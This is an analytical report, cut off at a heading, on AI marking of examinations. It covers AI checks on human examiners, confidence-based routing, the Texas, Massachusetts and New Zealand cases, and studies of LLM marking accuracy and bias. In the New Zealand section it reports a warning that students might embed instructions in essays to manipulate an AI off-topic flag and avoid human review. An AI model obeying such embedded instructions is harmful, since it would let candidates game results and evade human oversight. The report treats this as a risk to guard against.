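In AI checking, a senior examiner reads a script only if the examiner's mark and the AI's differ by more than a threshold the board has set in advance. Suppose the threshold is three marks and there are three history essays. The first examiner misses the last page of an essay and gives it 9. The AI gives it 16, so a senior examiner reads the whole essay and awards 17. The second examiner gives 17 to an essay with an unusual argument, but the AI fails to follow the argument and gives it 12. The senior examiner reads the essay and keeps the mark at 17. The third essay also has an unusual argument and deserves 18,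 but the examiner and the AI both miss its point and give it 12, so no senior examiner reads it. Shared mistakes like this are more likely if the developers trained the AI on examiners' marks, because it may have learned the examiners' weaknesses too.

The AI's poor judgement of the second essay took up some of a senior examiner's time but did the candidate no harm, which is the main attraction of the arrangement. The black-box problem is also less serious, because the final mark comes from a person who can give reasons for it. The AI's mark does not have to be explainable if its only effect is that someone reads the essay again.

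The board still has to decide whether senior examiners see the examiner's and the AI's marks when they review a script. Williamson says that reviewers must be confident in weighing the merits and likely risks of both marks, which suggests that they would see both. An unmarked copy would better protect their independence but take longer to mark. Senior examiners also need a rule about when to change a mark. If they replace the examiner's mark whenever they would have given a different one, they would be replacing one legitimate opinion with another, as reviews in England often did before 2016. Under the present rule for reviews, they would correct only errors.

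### How many errors a check could catch

Suppose examiners have marked 10,000 scripts and given 500 of them a mark that no one could defend. The AI check flags 80% of those scripts, which is 400. It also flags 10% of the 9,500 soundly marked scripts, which is 950. Senior examiners therefore have 1,350 scripts to review. If they correct all 400 errors among them, 100 wrongly marked scripts remain, and the share of wrongly marked scripts falls from 5% to 1%.

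Only about 30% of the reviews find anything wrong, but they are more efficient than random checks. If senior examiners picked 1,350 scripts at random, they would expect to find about 68 errors, and they would have to read 8,000 scripts to find 400. These figures are invented, however, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Wrongly marked, of 10,000 | Errors flagged | Sound scripts flagged | Reviews | Errors caught | Errors left | Reviews per error caught |
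|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 10% | 1,350 | 400 | 100 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 80% | 20% | 2,300 | 400 | 100 | 5.8 |
| 500 | 50% | 10% | 1,200 | 250 | 250 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 80% | 10% | 1,070 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |

The last row describes a paper that examiners already mark well. The AI is as good at spotting errors as in the first row, but there are so few errors that most reviews are false alarms. An essay paper should have more errors to find, but it will also have more honest disagreement, which increases the share of sound scripts that the AI flags. A board could raise the threshold to cut reviews, but it would then miss more errors.

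### Why the AI is not just a second examiner

An AI that checks an examiner's marks differs from the second marker in double marking. McCaffrey and colleagues (2022), whose ETS guidelines Williamson quotes, warn that a gap between an AI and a person is "not parallel" to a gap between two people. The gap between two examiners reflects their individual quirks, while the gap between an examiner and an AI may also contain a systematic difference between the way people mark and the way the AI marks.

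The arithmetic is simple:

examiner's mark − AI's mark = examiner's error − AI's error

If the AI's errors were random, they would hide some examiners' mistakes and raise some false alarms, but no kind of candidate would do worse than another. But suppose the AI is always two marks too harsh on essays with poor spelling, on a paper where spelling should not count. It would give 13 to such an essay that deserves 15. An examiner who is two marks too generous gives the essay 17, four above the AI, and it goes to review. An examiner who is five marks too harsh gives it 10, only three below the AI, and it doesn't. For weak spellers, the check would pick up small mistakes in their favour and miss much larger ones against them.

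Such a bias would be hard to see in an overall agreement figure. Bauckham cites a study by Johnson and Zhang in which a scoring algorithm appeared to treat racial and ethnic groups differently. Williamson therefore recommends that boards keep checking whether discrepancies affect some groups of candidates more than others. She also cites Newton's observation that the public tolerates random marking error better than bias, because examinations exist partly to replace nepotism and bribery as ways of sharing out opportunities. A biased AI does less harm as a checker than as a marker, since its marks never enter the total, but it still influences which candidates get a second reading.

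The AI's regularity also helps the board check examiners rather than individual scripts. Suppose the gap between an examiner's mark and the AI's mark typically varies by three marks from script to script. Over 100 scripts, the average gap has a standard error of 3 ÷ √100, or 0.3 marks. An examiner whose average gap is one mark below colleagues' would stand out quite clearly, provided the software allocates scripts at random. The AI's general harshness or generosity doesn't affect the comparison, because it shifts every examiner's average equally. So an AI that is too unreliable to trust on any one essay might still be good at finding a harsh examiner, and much quicker than a handful of seeds.

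### Better marks but little saving

AI checking doesn't save time or money or reduce the number of examiners needed, which is what most people who want AI in marking hope it will do. Every examiner marks as many scripts as before, and senior examiners also have reviews to do. If the first row of the table applied to all 17 million scripts from summer 2025, there would be about 2.3 million reviews. At the average load, that equals the work of nearly 10,000 examiner contracts, and it would fall on the most experienced examiners in the few weeks before results. The true burden would be smaller, because reviewing one flagged question takes less time than marking a whole script, but it would still be noticeable to a board.

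One reply is that the saving from AI checking depends on what it is compared with. In the example, having a second examiner mark every script would mean reading all 10,000 again, while AI checking would require 1,350 reviews. AI checking would give every script a second opinion of some kind before results come out, which boards cannot now afford. It could also catch marks that are too generous, which schools have no reason to challenge.

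The value of AI checking depends on how inaccurate the marking is now. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reported research suggesting that these pupils would have passed if senior examiners had decided their grades. Presumably other pupils passed because their examiner was generous. AI checking would help some of the 40,000, but not those who missed the grade by a mark or two because of a marking difference too small to trigger a review. To help them, the board would have to lower the threshold for review until a large share of English scripts were reviewed.

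The assessment industry would like AI to do more than check examiners. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that boards have never relied on a single human judgement, and use moderation and double marking because examiners tire and drift from the standard. That is a good argument for checking examiners, but the association's main example is a project that used routing, which could save more than checking. The AI marked responses and passed those it had low confidence in to people, and its marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time.

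No English exam board appears to have announced a trial or live use of AI checking on its own GCSE or A-level scripts in 2025 or 2026. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* comes closest to such an announcement. RM sells assessment software to awarding organisations and is adding AI marking to its platform, so it has a commercial interest. It says that work with existing customers has shown the benefits of AI marking, but it names no customers and gives no results. It also says that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

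A trial would be valuable even if it saved nothing, because it would produce the evidence that Ofqual says is missing. For its own questions and candidates, the board would have an examiner's mark and an independent AI mark on every script, and a senior examiner's verdict wherever the two were far apart. Senior examiners would also need to mark a random sample of the scripts that the AI did not flag, without seeing either mark, because otherwise the board would never learn about the 100 errors that got through. Candidates would face little extra risk during the trial. If the senior examiners agreed with the AI's mark more often than with the first examiner's, the board would struggle to explain why only the examiner's mark should count.

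## The view that AI should mark and people should take the exceptions

If senior examiners did agree with the AI more often than with the first examiner, a board could let the AI's marks count. Examiners would then mark only the responses that the AI handles badly, or those where a mistake would do most harm. Ofqual's rules are an obstacle to this in England, but Texas, Massachusetts and New Zealand already let AI give most of the marks for writing in some of their school tests.

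### Saving examiners for the hard scripts

In *AI no substitute for human judgement?*, an article for Times Higher Education, Sarpong (2026) bases his case on fatigue. A lecturer who marks 100 postgraduate finance scripts has to follow each numerical error through every later step that depends on it, and working memory is limited. Sarpong argues that by about the 40th script the marker is relying on mental short cuts, and the feedback is bound to be worse than it was on the fifth. He gives no marking data for those numbers, and the theory he draws on explains why markers would tire but not when. He also thinks examiners overrate their own knowledge. An external examiner who doesn't understand the statistical method in a doctoral thesis may skim that chapter and rely on professional standing to avoid being found out.

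Sarpong wants AI to do the routine checking while the academic acts as editor and adjudicator. He goes too far when he calls language models "flawless" at comparing facts with a rubric. His academic would also review the AI's critiques and refine the feedback, which is more work than taking only the exceptions, and he concedes that this arrangement might not save much time. The e-Assessment Association is closer to the view that people should take only the exceptions, since the project it praises used routing, with an audit trail for every decision.

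The cost of marking affects which questions an examination can include. Texas redesigned its school tests in 2023 to include six to seven times as many written questions, and according to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade*, using only human scorers would have cost up to $20 million more a year. New Zealand's education minister told RNZ (2025) that without AI, her plans for new school qualifications would probably need a "massive injection" of money. This may be the best argument for the view. A board that can't afford to mark essays will set fewer of them, and some error in the marks may be worth accepting to keep them.

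Candidates might also get their results sooner. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority's web page *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* credits AI marking and other improvements with returning results 3.5 to 4.5 weeks earlier in 2025 than in 2024. Earlier results give students who fail more time to prepare for their next attempt.

Routing may make examiners tire faster, though, because it would take away the many easy scripts in an ordinary batch. Examiners who spend all day on strange arguments and borderline cases may also lose their sense of what ordinary work looks like. The board would probably have to mix some easy scripts back in.

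### How a response reaches an examiner

Suppose a board wants to use routing for the 25-mark history question. Before the examination, developers run the AI on essays that senior examiners have marked and that were not used to train it. The AI gives each essay a mark and a confidence score, which estimates how likely an examiner would be to give the same mark. The developers then check the confidence scores against the examiners' marks. If the AI's mark was acceptable on 98% of essays with a confidence score above 0.9, but on only 88% of the others, the board might choose 0.9 as its threshold.

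During live marking, the AI's mark stands on every essay above the threshold. An essay below it goes to an examiner, who marks it without seeing the AI's mark, and the examiner's mark counts. The board can also send some essays to examiners whatever their confidence score, such as those that are off topic or close to a pass mark. Examiners then mark a random audit sample of the essays above the threshold to check whether the AI is as accurate on live essays as it was in the trial.

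A confidence score predicts whether the AI's mark will agree with an examiner's, and examiners can be wrong. An AI that has learned examiners' weaknesses might undervalue an unusual argument and still have high confidence in its mark. Because the confidence score would be above the threshold, the essay would never go to an examiner who might have seen its merits.

### What routing does to the number of errors

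Suppose there are 100,000 responses. The AI's confidence is high on 75,000 of them, and it gives the wrong mark to 2% of those. On the other 25,000 it gets 12% wrong. Examiners get 4% wrong in each group.

| Who marks | Wrong marks among the 75,000 | Wrong marks among the 25,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,500 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Examiners alone | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Routing | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
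| Routing with useless confidence scores | 3,375 | 1,000 | 4,375 |

Routing makes the fewest errors even though this AI is worse than the examiners overall. Examiners mark the 25,000 doubtful responses whether the board uses routing or has them mark everything, so the difference between those two systems comes entirely from the other 75,000:

75,000 × (2% − 4%) = −1,500

Sending only the low-confidence responses to examiners is more accurate than having examiners mark everything only if the AI makes fewer mistakes than they do on the responses where its confidence is high. The AI's average accuracy across all responses can't show whether it does.

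The last row of the table shows what happens if the confidence scores are no better than chance. The AI then gets 4.5% wrong on both sides of the threshold, and the board would do better to leave all the marking to examiners. Even with good confidence scores, the gain may be smaller than in the example, because examiners probably find the doubtful responses harder too. If they get 8% of those wrong and about 2.7% of the others, they still make 4,000 errors when they mark everything, but routing now leaves 3,500.

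The 1,500 confident errors are the main weakness of routing. They account for 60% of the errors remaining in the example, and nobody sees the affected responses unless they fall into the audit sample or someone complains. Most of the 4,000 errors in all-human marking would also go unnoticed, but the AI's errors are more likely to share a single cause, so most of them might affect one kind of candidate.

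An audit sample would help the board to detect this but would repair very little. In a random sample of 1,000 high-confidence responses, the board should expect about 20 wrong marks, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 11 and 29. If it found 45, it would know that something had changed since the trial. But an examiner working alone would also make about 40 mistakes on the same responses, so most of the disagreements would be the examiner's fault, and a second examiner would have to settle them. Correcting the wrong marks in the sample would still leave about 1,480 of the 1,500 errors.

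### Texas and its rescoring disputes

Since December 2023, Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers in the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which pupils take from third grade to high school. The stakes are high for schools as well as pupils, because the state rates schools largely on these results and can take over a district if one of its schools fails for five years in a row.

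The engine is a trained model, though the state's education agency denies that it is AI "such as ChatGPT". The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency developed it with 3,000 responses that had been through two rounds of human scoring. According to Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the agency uses the engine on a question only if its scores match human scores as often as two human scorers' match each other, and have a similar spread. The engine then scores every response in English, while people score all the Spanish ones.

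At least a quarter of the English responses go to human scorers, whose scores replace the engine's. These include responses that the engine scored with low confidence, which are often on the border between two scores, and unusual responses, such as those with copied text or unfamiliar vocabulary. The agency also uses the human scores to monitor the engine. It does not say in its description how many of these responses it selects at random, and only a random selection could show how often the engine is wrong when its confidence is high.

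Texas needed far fewer people to score tests after it introduced the engine. The Texas Tribune reported a fall from about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 to fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The agency later told The Austin Chronicle that it had hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers than the previous total of about 15,000, saving around $9.8 million. The figures don't match, but both imply a cut of about two-thirds.

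Several districts have challenged the engine's scores. Dallas sent more than 5,000 tests back for people to rescore, and about a third received higher scores. In December 2025, 38 schools in Arlington received higher scores after rescoring, and some of their ratings rose by a letter grade.

These results are hard to interpret as evidence against the engine because the districts had an incentive to send back the tests that seemed to have been marked too low. Even if the engine and the human scorers disagreed only at random, rescoring a selection of low marks would raise many of them. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* quotes an opinion by a judge, Brister, who accepted that rescoring could show whether an engine and a person agreed but not necessarily which was right. A random sample of the engine's scores, each rescored by two people who couldn't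 see the original, would be much better evidence. DeMatthews, an education professor at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that the rescoring was a cause for concern but not decisive evidence. He worries more about what happens after an engine has been running for a few years and "people stop checking".

Texas has since made rescoring less dependent on complaints. Under the 2023 rules, a district or parent could ask for a person to rescore a response, for a fee that the agency waived if the score changed. Texas Education Agency (2026) announced that, from the December 2025 tests, it would automatically rescore the long essays of any pupil within one point of the next performance level. This helps families who wouldn't have known to ask or couldn't have paid, but it doesn't help a pupil whose essay was wrongly scored zero and who therefore finished several points below the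 next level.

Some marking problems in Texas don't come from the engine. In September 2026 the state gave about 27,200 pupils extra credit after experts reviewed their answers, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The engine had marked none of those answers, which were short typed responses of a word, number or phrase. The experts were looking for answers that deserved credit but didn't fit the original rules, such as "ferst" for "first".

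New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that the state's contractor normally routes 15% to 25% of essays to people, but that the state returned to human marking in 2024 because the AI was not yet trained to score its new writing questions. English boards would have the same problem every year with an engine of this type.

### The Massachusetts essays

When it was considering automated scoring, the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) expected it to be quick and consistent and to allow sophisticated routing. The state now uses AI to score the essays in its MCAS school tests, and people also score 10% of the essays as a check.

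In the summer of 2025 a technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), an article on Boston.com, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed in mid-July that pupils' preliminary scores didn't match their essays. Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, looked at three essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it six. The district told the state, and the contractor investigated and rescored the affected essays.

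The department says this shows that its checks worked, since it sends schools preliminary results so that they can report problems. That is partly fair, because the state corrected the scores before families would normally have received their full reports. But the teacher found the fault, while the 10% human check apparently did not. If the check was a random sample, it should have included about 140 of the faulty essays, but among 75,000 sampled essays they would barely have changed the overall agreement rate. To find them, someone would have had to look at the individual essays where the AI's score and the person's differed most.

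Unlike any examiner in a routing system, the teacher knew what the pupils could do and could see the essays beside the scores. A candidate who sits a licensing examination alone has no such teacher. Crocker-Roberge still thinks AI marking could get useful results to schools quickly, but suggests that a 10% human check may not be enough for high-stakes results.

### New Zealand's literacy test

New Zealand sends a larger share of its scripts to people. Students must meet a literacy requirement to gain the NCEA, the national school qualification, and usually take the writing test in Year 10, at about 14. NZQA piloted AI marking on over 36,000 writing assessments in 2024 and used it on more than 55,000 in May 2025. 1News' *AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025) quotes NZQA's chief executive, Klinkum, describing this as AI doing "the first sweep of marking".

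For the May 2025 round, 43 experienced markers marked 20,128 responses without seeing the AI's scores. NZQA put this at over 36% of the total. The markers took the responses near the pass mark and all those with a low-confidence flag. Each student wrote two pieces, and if either met these criteria, people marked both.

A newer model went live in May 2026, and the authority commissioned a review from the New Zealand Council for Educational Research. As Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, describe it, about 30% of scripts went to people:

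| Reason for sending the script to a person | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Low confidence, or a concern about the student's safety | 5,500 |
| An unusually low or high AI score | Up to 1,000 |
| A score near the pass mark | 10,000 |

Most of the human marking therefore went to scripts where a mark or two could decide whether the student passed, even though the AI's confidence may have been high. This is a sensible addition to routing by confidence, because a small error harms a student much more at the pass mark than elsewhere.

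Each piece of writing gets up to four marks on each of four criteria, for a maximum of 16. The AI's total matched the human marker's exactly on 40.1% of the pieces that people marked and was within one mark on 84.5%, with a QWK of 0.872. On average, the AI's total was 0.29 marks lower. Only about 254 of 129,624 comparisons on single criteria differed by two marks or more. The AI distinguished between content, language and structure less well than the human markers did. Its marks for those three criteria had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 with one another, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for the human markers. A student with good ideas in a muddled order might therefore get a reasonable total but misleading marks for the separate criteria.

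Dong and Darr judge the model fit for continued use, but point out that these figures come from scripts chosen because they were risky or borderline, so they don't show how the AI performs on all scripts. They suggest adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts. Until NZQA does so, it has no good estimate of the number of confident errors, which corresponds to the 1,500 in the worked example.

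Some of the routing was also wasteful. In the September 2025 round, 1,360 of the responses flagged for human attention, about a quarter, were blank, and a simple program could have removed them. More worryingly, a student might be able to influence the flag itself. A language model checks whether a response is off topic, and Dong and Darr warn that students might write instructions into their essays to manipulate it. If this worked, the essay would not go to a human marker, who would be most likely to notice the instructions.

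Dong and Darr also suggest that NZQA could reduce the group near the pass mark, or have markers review the AI's scores instead of marking blind. Either change would save work, but showing markers the scores would make their marks less independent where the result matters most.

New Zealand's government wants to go further. Stanford, the education minister, said AI marking was as good as human marking, if not better, and Newstalk ZB's *Educators 'not convinced' AI fit to grade school assessments* (2025) reported that the authority was confident AI could mark almost all assessments by 2028. Dong and Darr say each new subject would need its own training data, a redesigned model and fresh tests of accuracy and fairness, so their findings don't support such a broad claim.

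The secondary teachers' union, the PPTA, is not convinced either. In *Chris Abercrombie*, an August 2025 radio interview on Heather du Plessis-Allan Drive, its president said that markers sometimes have to work out what a student is trying to say, and he doubted that AI could do this yet. In 2026, the Otago Daily Times' *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'* reported the union's warning about the risks of AI marking.

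Routing meets Abercrombie's objection only if it sends people the scripts that contain a good idea in clumsy writing. NZQA gives repetition and shortness as examples of why the AI might flag a response. A clumsy paragraph may be neither short nor repetitive, so it could easily stay with the AI unless the score fell near the pass mark.

In School News' *Deputy principals concerned over new SMART tool, union says* (2026), the PPTA also said that teachers had to review AI marks to make results fair, which probably increased their workloads overall. It was referring to SMART, a separate assessment tool that schools run themselves. Teachers check SMART's marks on top of their other work, whereas NZQA pays contracted markers to do the checking.

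### English-language tests

English tests for university admission and visas have gone furthest with automated scoring, though they differ in how much they leave to people. The Duolingo English Test, which candidates take at home, scores writing and speaking automatically, and people review the recordings for cheating. The exceptions people handle mostly concern the candidate's conduct rather than the quality of their English.

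IELTS, whose speaking test is a conversation with an examiner, argues that a hybrid of AI and people is essential for now. It accepts that automarkers are quick, consistent and good at measuring features such as speech rate and long pauses. They are less reliable at judging how candidates take turns in a conversation or imply meaning, and a strong accent can make speech harder for them to analyse. They may also do badly with candidates whose backgrounds were rare in their training data. IELTS competes with automated tests, so it has a commercial reason to stress what examiners add, but these difficulties are real. They also affect routing, because low confidence is a useful signal only if the AI's confidence falls when a candidate has an unfamiliar accent.

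The automarker for Linguaskill, a Cambridge English test, shows how an older engine could misjudge good English. Xu explains in *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Human* that one way it assessed vocabulary was to take pairs of neighbouring words and find the level of learners who used similar pairs. This works for ordinary sentences but much less well for a joke or an original metaphor, because few learners at any level will have put those words together. Xu's answer is to combine the automarker with examiners. Today's language models handle jokes far better than a system that counts word pairs, so this weakness is probably much smaller now.

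### AI judges and comparative judgement

No More Marking, a British assessment company, uses AI without asking it for a mark at all. In comparative judgement, a judge sees two scripts and chooses the better one. After many such choices by many judges, a statistical model places all the scripts on a single scale. In the usual model, if script A has quality *a* and script B has quality *b*,

probability that A wins = e^(*a* − *b*) ÷ (1 + e^(*a* − *b*))

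Two equally good scripts each win half the time. A script that is one unit better than another wins about 73% of the time, and one two units better wins about 88%. The model estimates the quality of each script by finding the values that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Judges don't have to decide whether an essay is worth 16 or 17, so it doesn't matter if one would be more generous than another.

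The company began using AI judges alongside human ones in 2025. In its standard arrangement, AI makes 90% of the judgements and people make 10%, which is enough for people to see every script twice. If each script appeared in 20 comparisons, for example, people would judge two of those comparisons. Unlike routing, this doesn't concentrate examiners' time on the hard scripts, but it does give every candidate's work some human attention before the results come out.

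Christodoulou (2026), the company's director of education, reviewed the first year's evidence with its chief executive, Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*. On creative writing, two people choose the same script about 85% of the time, while the AI and a person agree 82% to 83% of the time. AI judges agree with one another more than human judges do. When the company split schools between AI and human judges, pupils' results correlated similarly with their earlier results in both groups. AI judgements of Australian pupils in Years 2 to 6 also showed writing improving quickly at first and then more slowly, as expected.

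Christodoulou reads the cases where the AI and people disagree most, and she reports that most come from human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. She has tried to think of ways to trick the AI judges into giving an undeserved top mark and hasn't found one. Even so, she wants people to remain involved, because pupils should learn to write in ways that other people appreciate.

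This evidence comes from the company that sells the product, and it concerns children's writing in school assessments. The 82% agreement rate might also hide a good deal of disagreement about scripts of similar quality, because two judges choosing at random would agree half the time, and almost anyone can agree when one script is far better than the other. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that the AI still struggles with responses unlike its training data, and that they have not yet compared its results with outside tests of reading or mathematics. They also don't know whether teaching will change once pupils and teachers know that AI is the judge. Independent researchers could test most of this by giving the same scripts to AI judges and to a large panel of experienced examiners.

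No More Marking's *Double Marker*, a system for practice GCSE English papers, converts the AI's scale of better and worse scripts into marks under an exam board's mark scheme. Teachers mark a small sample in the ordinary way, without seeing the AI's results, and the software then adjusts the AI's scale to fit their marks. Each teacher marks the equivalent of six or seven scripts, and a senior marker can overrule the AI where its marks and a teacher's differ widely. The company piloted the system with 14 schools in June and July 2026 and planned to run it with 50 after the October half-term.

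Handwriting is still a problem. One school, commenting on No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale*, had noticed errors in the software's transcriptions and suspected they were more common with very young writers. It kept using AI because its assessments were usually low-stakes, but an exam board marking GCSEs could not give that reason.

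## Whether AI marks are accurate and valid enough

Both routing and AI checking depend on how good the AI's marks are. In 2026 researchers compared AI marks with human marks on several kinds of real student work. In some tests the AI came closer to the examiners' average than a second examiner would have, and in others it gave almost every student zero.

### Psychology essays at three universities

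OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* reports one of the larger tests of AI marking on long essays. A team led from Cambridge collected 761 psychology essays from 125 student volunteers at three English universities. University staff had already marked the essays for the students' degrees. The team had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mark every essay without any marked examples, then took a weighted average of the three marks. Marks run from 0 to 100, with a First starting at 70 and the lower degree bands at 60, 50 and 40.

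| University | AI in the same degree band as the human mark | Average gap in marks | QWK | Standard deviation of human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 8.6 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 6.8 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 11.2 |

The last column comes from the project's research paper, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, by Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026). It helps explain the difference in QWK between Cambridge and Nottingham. The AI was 5.2 marks out on average at both, but Nottingham's marks were closer together, which lowers QWK. Manchester Metropolitan had the widest spread, which should have raised its QWK, so the AI really did agree less with the markers there. The universities differed in their assignments, students and marking habits, and the study can't show which of these mattered.

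For each model, the team tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the essays and kept the one with the smallest errors, which produced these figures. For Claude and Gemini, the chosen prompt contained no mark scheme. It gave the university's usual distribution of grades and asked the model either to choose a degree band first or to score several aspects of the essay separately. An examination board could hardly defend marks from a system that had not been given the criteria, even if they were a little closer to the examiners' marks.

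Corsi and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was in its mark, and found the answers uninformative. This suggests that routing scripts by asking a general-purpose model whether it is sure would be unreliable.

### Marks squeezed towards the middle

The models tended to avoid high and low marks. On average, every model gave several marks less than the human marker to essays the human had marked at 75, and several more to essays the human had marked at 50. The AI and human marks matched, on average, between the upper 50s and the low 60s. The spread of the AI marks was 0.47 to 0.82 times that of the human marks, depending on the model and university. Telling the models to avoid this tendency did not eliminate it.

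To see what squeezing does at grade boundaries, suppose that

AI mark = 60 + 0.6 × (human mark − 60)

The AI gives 67 to an essay that deserves 72, a First. Only essays worth about 77 or more get a First. An essay that should fail with 38 gets 47 and passes. The boundary at 60 is unaffected. The harm therefore falls on candidates near the top and bottom boundaries, and those boundaries may decide who gets a competitive place or a licence.

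If AI marked every script, a board could undo the squeezing by moving the boundary for a First to 66. English boards set grade boundaries after marking anyway. But the AI also makes random errors, and a random error of three marks on the squeezed scale is equivalent to five marks on the original one, so more candidates would end up on the wrong side of the boundary. With routing, a strong candidate would also do better if their script happened to go to an examiner, because only the AI's marks would be squeezed.

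Errors from squeezing also add up over a whole paper. If a candidate writes four essays and each mark has an independent random error of about two marks, the errors partly cancel and the total is out by about four. If the AI marks a strong candidate two marks too low on every essay, the total is out by eight. When different examiners mark a candidate's answers, their individual quirks can cancel, but one model marking the whole paper would make the same kind of error each time.

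AI marks would be somewhat less spread out than human marks even if the AI were perfect. Human marks contain some luck, so the essays with the highest marks include more than their share of lucky ones, and an ideal marker would give them slightly lower marks. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.7, the ideal marker's spread would be √0.7, or about 0.84, of the human spread. Claude's figure of 0.82 at Nottingham is close to this, so it may not be a fault. Gemini's figure of 0.47 at Cambridge would fit an ideal marker only if the human marks had a reliability of about 0.22, which would itself be a serious problem.

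In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) found that AI squeezed marks together much more. They had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays. According to their statistical model, the AI would give about 66 to an essay that a person marked at 50, and about 67 to one that a person marked at 80.

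### Rewards for length and vocabulary

OPRAISE found that the AI gave somewhat higher marks to essays that were longer or had more complex sentences, a wider vocabulary or more linking words. These features were almost unrelated to the human marks. The effects were small, and the AI may have been responding to something else in the essays rather than to these features themselves. But the difference is a reason to doubt that the AI and the examiners were measuring the same construct.

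*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, November 2026) found the opposite for length. It tested 18 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 1,000 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. Essay length had a correlation of 0.73 with the human scores, which ranged from 1 to 6, but only 0.42 with the typical model's scores. The models scored short essays too high and long ones too low.

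The difference probably comes from the writers. A 12-year-old who writes 600 words has usually developed an argument further than one who stops at 200, so length is some evidence of quality. University essays often have a word limit, and a longer essay within that limit may just be wordier.

Rangel and Davalos then tried scoring the essays by length alone. They used 100 human-scored essays to decide how many words should earn each score, and applied those cut-offs to the others. This method reached a QWK of 0.688, while the best of the 18 models reached 0.604 when marking from the rubric. Length alone therefore came close to the minimum of 0.70 that developers commonly require before using an automated system.

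Combining the word count with the average score from the three best models raised the QWK to 0.758, slightly above the 0.745 reported for two human raters. In one run, the formula was

combined score = −6.91 + 0.57 × average AI score + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

Doubling an essay's length adds 1.39 × ln 2, or about 0.96, to the combined score. That is nearly a point on a six-point scale, and as much as the essay would gain if the models' average score rose by 1.7. The formula agrees better with human scores than the AI does alone, but it would be a worse way to mark an examination because candidates would write more once they heard about it.

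### Why agreement between models proves little

OPRAISE's three models agreed with one another much more closely than with the human markers, with a QWK above 0.74 for every pair of models. Each model was also consistent. When the team asked for marks again, GPT-5.4 gave the same mark 84% of the time, and the other two did so at least 98% of the time.

Averaging the marks of three models, as one might with three examiners, helps much less when the models make similar errors. It cuts the typical error by about 42% if their errors are independent, but by only about 7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose a panel of examiners would give an essay 75 and the models give it 64, 65 and 66. The models agree closely, but their average is ten marks too low. Corsi and colleagues found that the weighted average was no more accurate than the best single model at any of the universities in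 their study.

The models shared errors on the American essays too. On 36 of the 1,000, at least two-thirds of the models gave scores two or more points away from the human score, and most of those essays had a human score of 5 or 6. Agreement between models still has some use. Rangel and Davalos found that the models that agreed best with the others also tended to agree best with people, so a model that disagrees with all the others is probably poor.

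### Two computer-science examinations

Some of the most favourable results come from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used a computer-vision examination in which 570 students had to write working programs. Two people had independently marked every script out of 35, and their marks differed by 2.61 on average. The best AI set-up, which used Gemini 3 Flash, was only 1.64 marks away from the average of the two human marks.

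That comparison favours the AI, because averaging two people's marks removes some of their errors. If an AI had random errors as large as a human grader's, its typical distance from the graders' average would be about 2.26 marks, which is √(1.5 ÷ 2), or 0.87, times the distance between the graders. GPT-5.5's figure of 2.43 is smaller than the distance between the graders but above 2.26, so it does not show that GPT-5.5 is better than a person. The figure of 1.64 is clearly good. Habibullah and colleagues also ran a fairer test, comparing the AI with each grader separately. Three Gemini set-ups did better than a human grader, GPT-5.5 did about as well, and Claude Opus 5 did worse.

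A stricter prompt made 14 of 17 open-weight models unusable. It instructed the models to award the minimum defensible score and included the line "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave an average of 0.00 out of 35. The leading commercial models were less affected, though GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

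The sentence about partial credit contradicted the rest of the prompt, which listed partial marks for each task. A principal examiner might add a sentence like it after seeing too many generous marks. On a second examination, in machine learning, the same strict wording made ten of the 17 models worse and seven better. The seven had been too generous before, so the extra harshness happened to cancel part of their error. A board would therefore have to test its exact wording on the examination it planned to mark.

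After fine-tuning on about 3,900 marked answers from the two examinations, five small open-weight models did at least as well as a human grader on both, and the strict wording hardly affected them. An exam board in England wouldn't have any marked answers to a new question in time to train a model on them. But models trained on one examination usually improved on the other as well, so training on earlier years' scripts might help.

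### A mathematics examination

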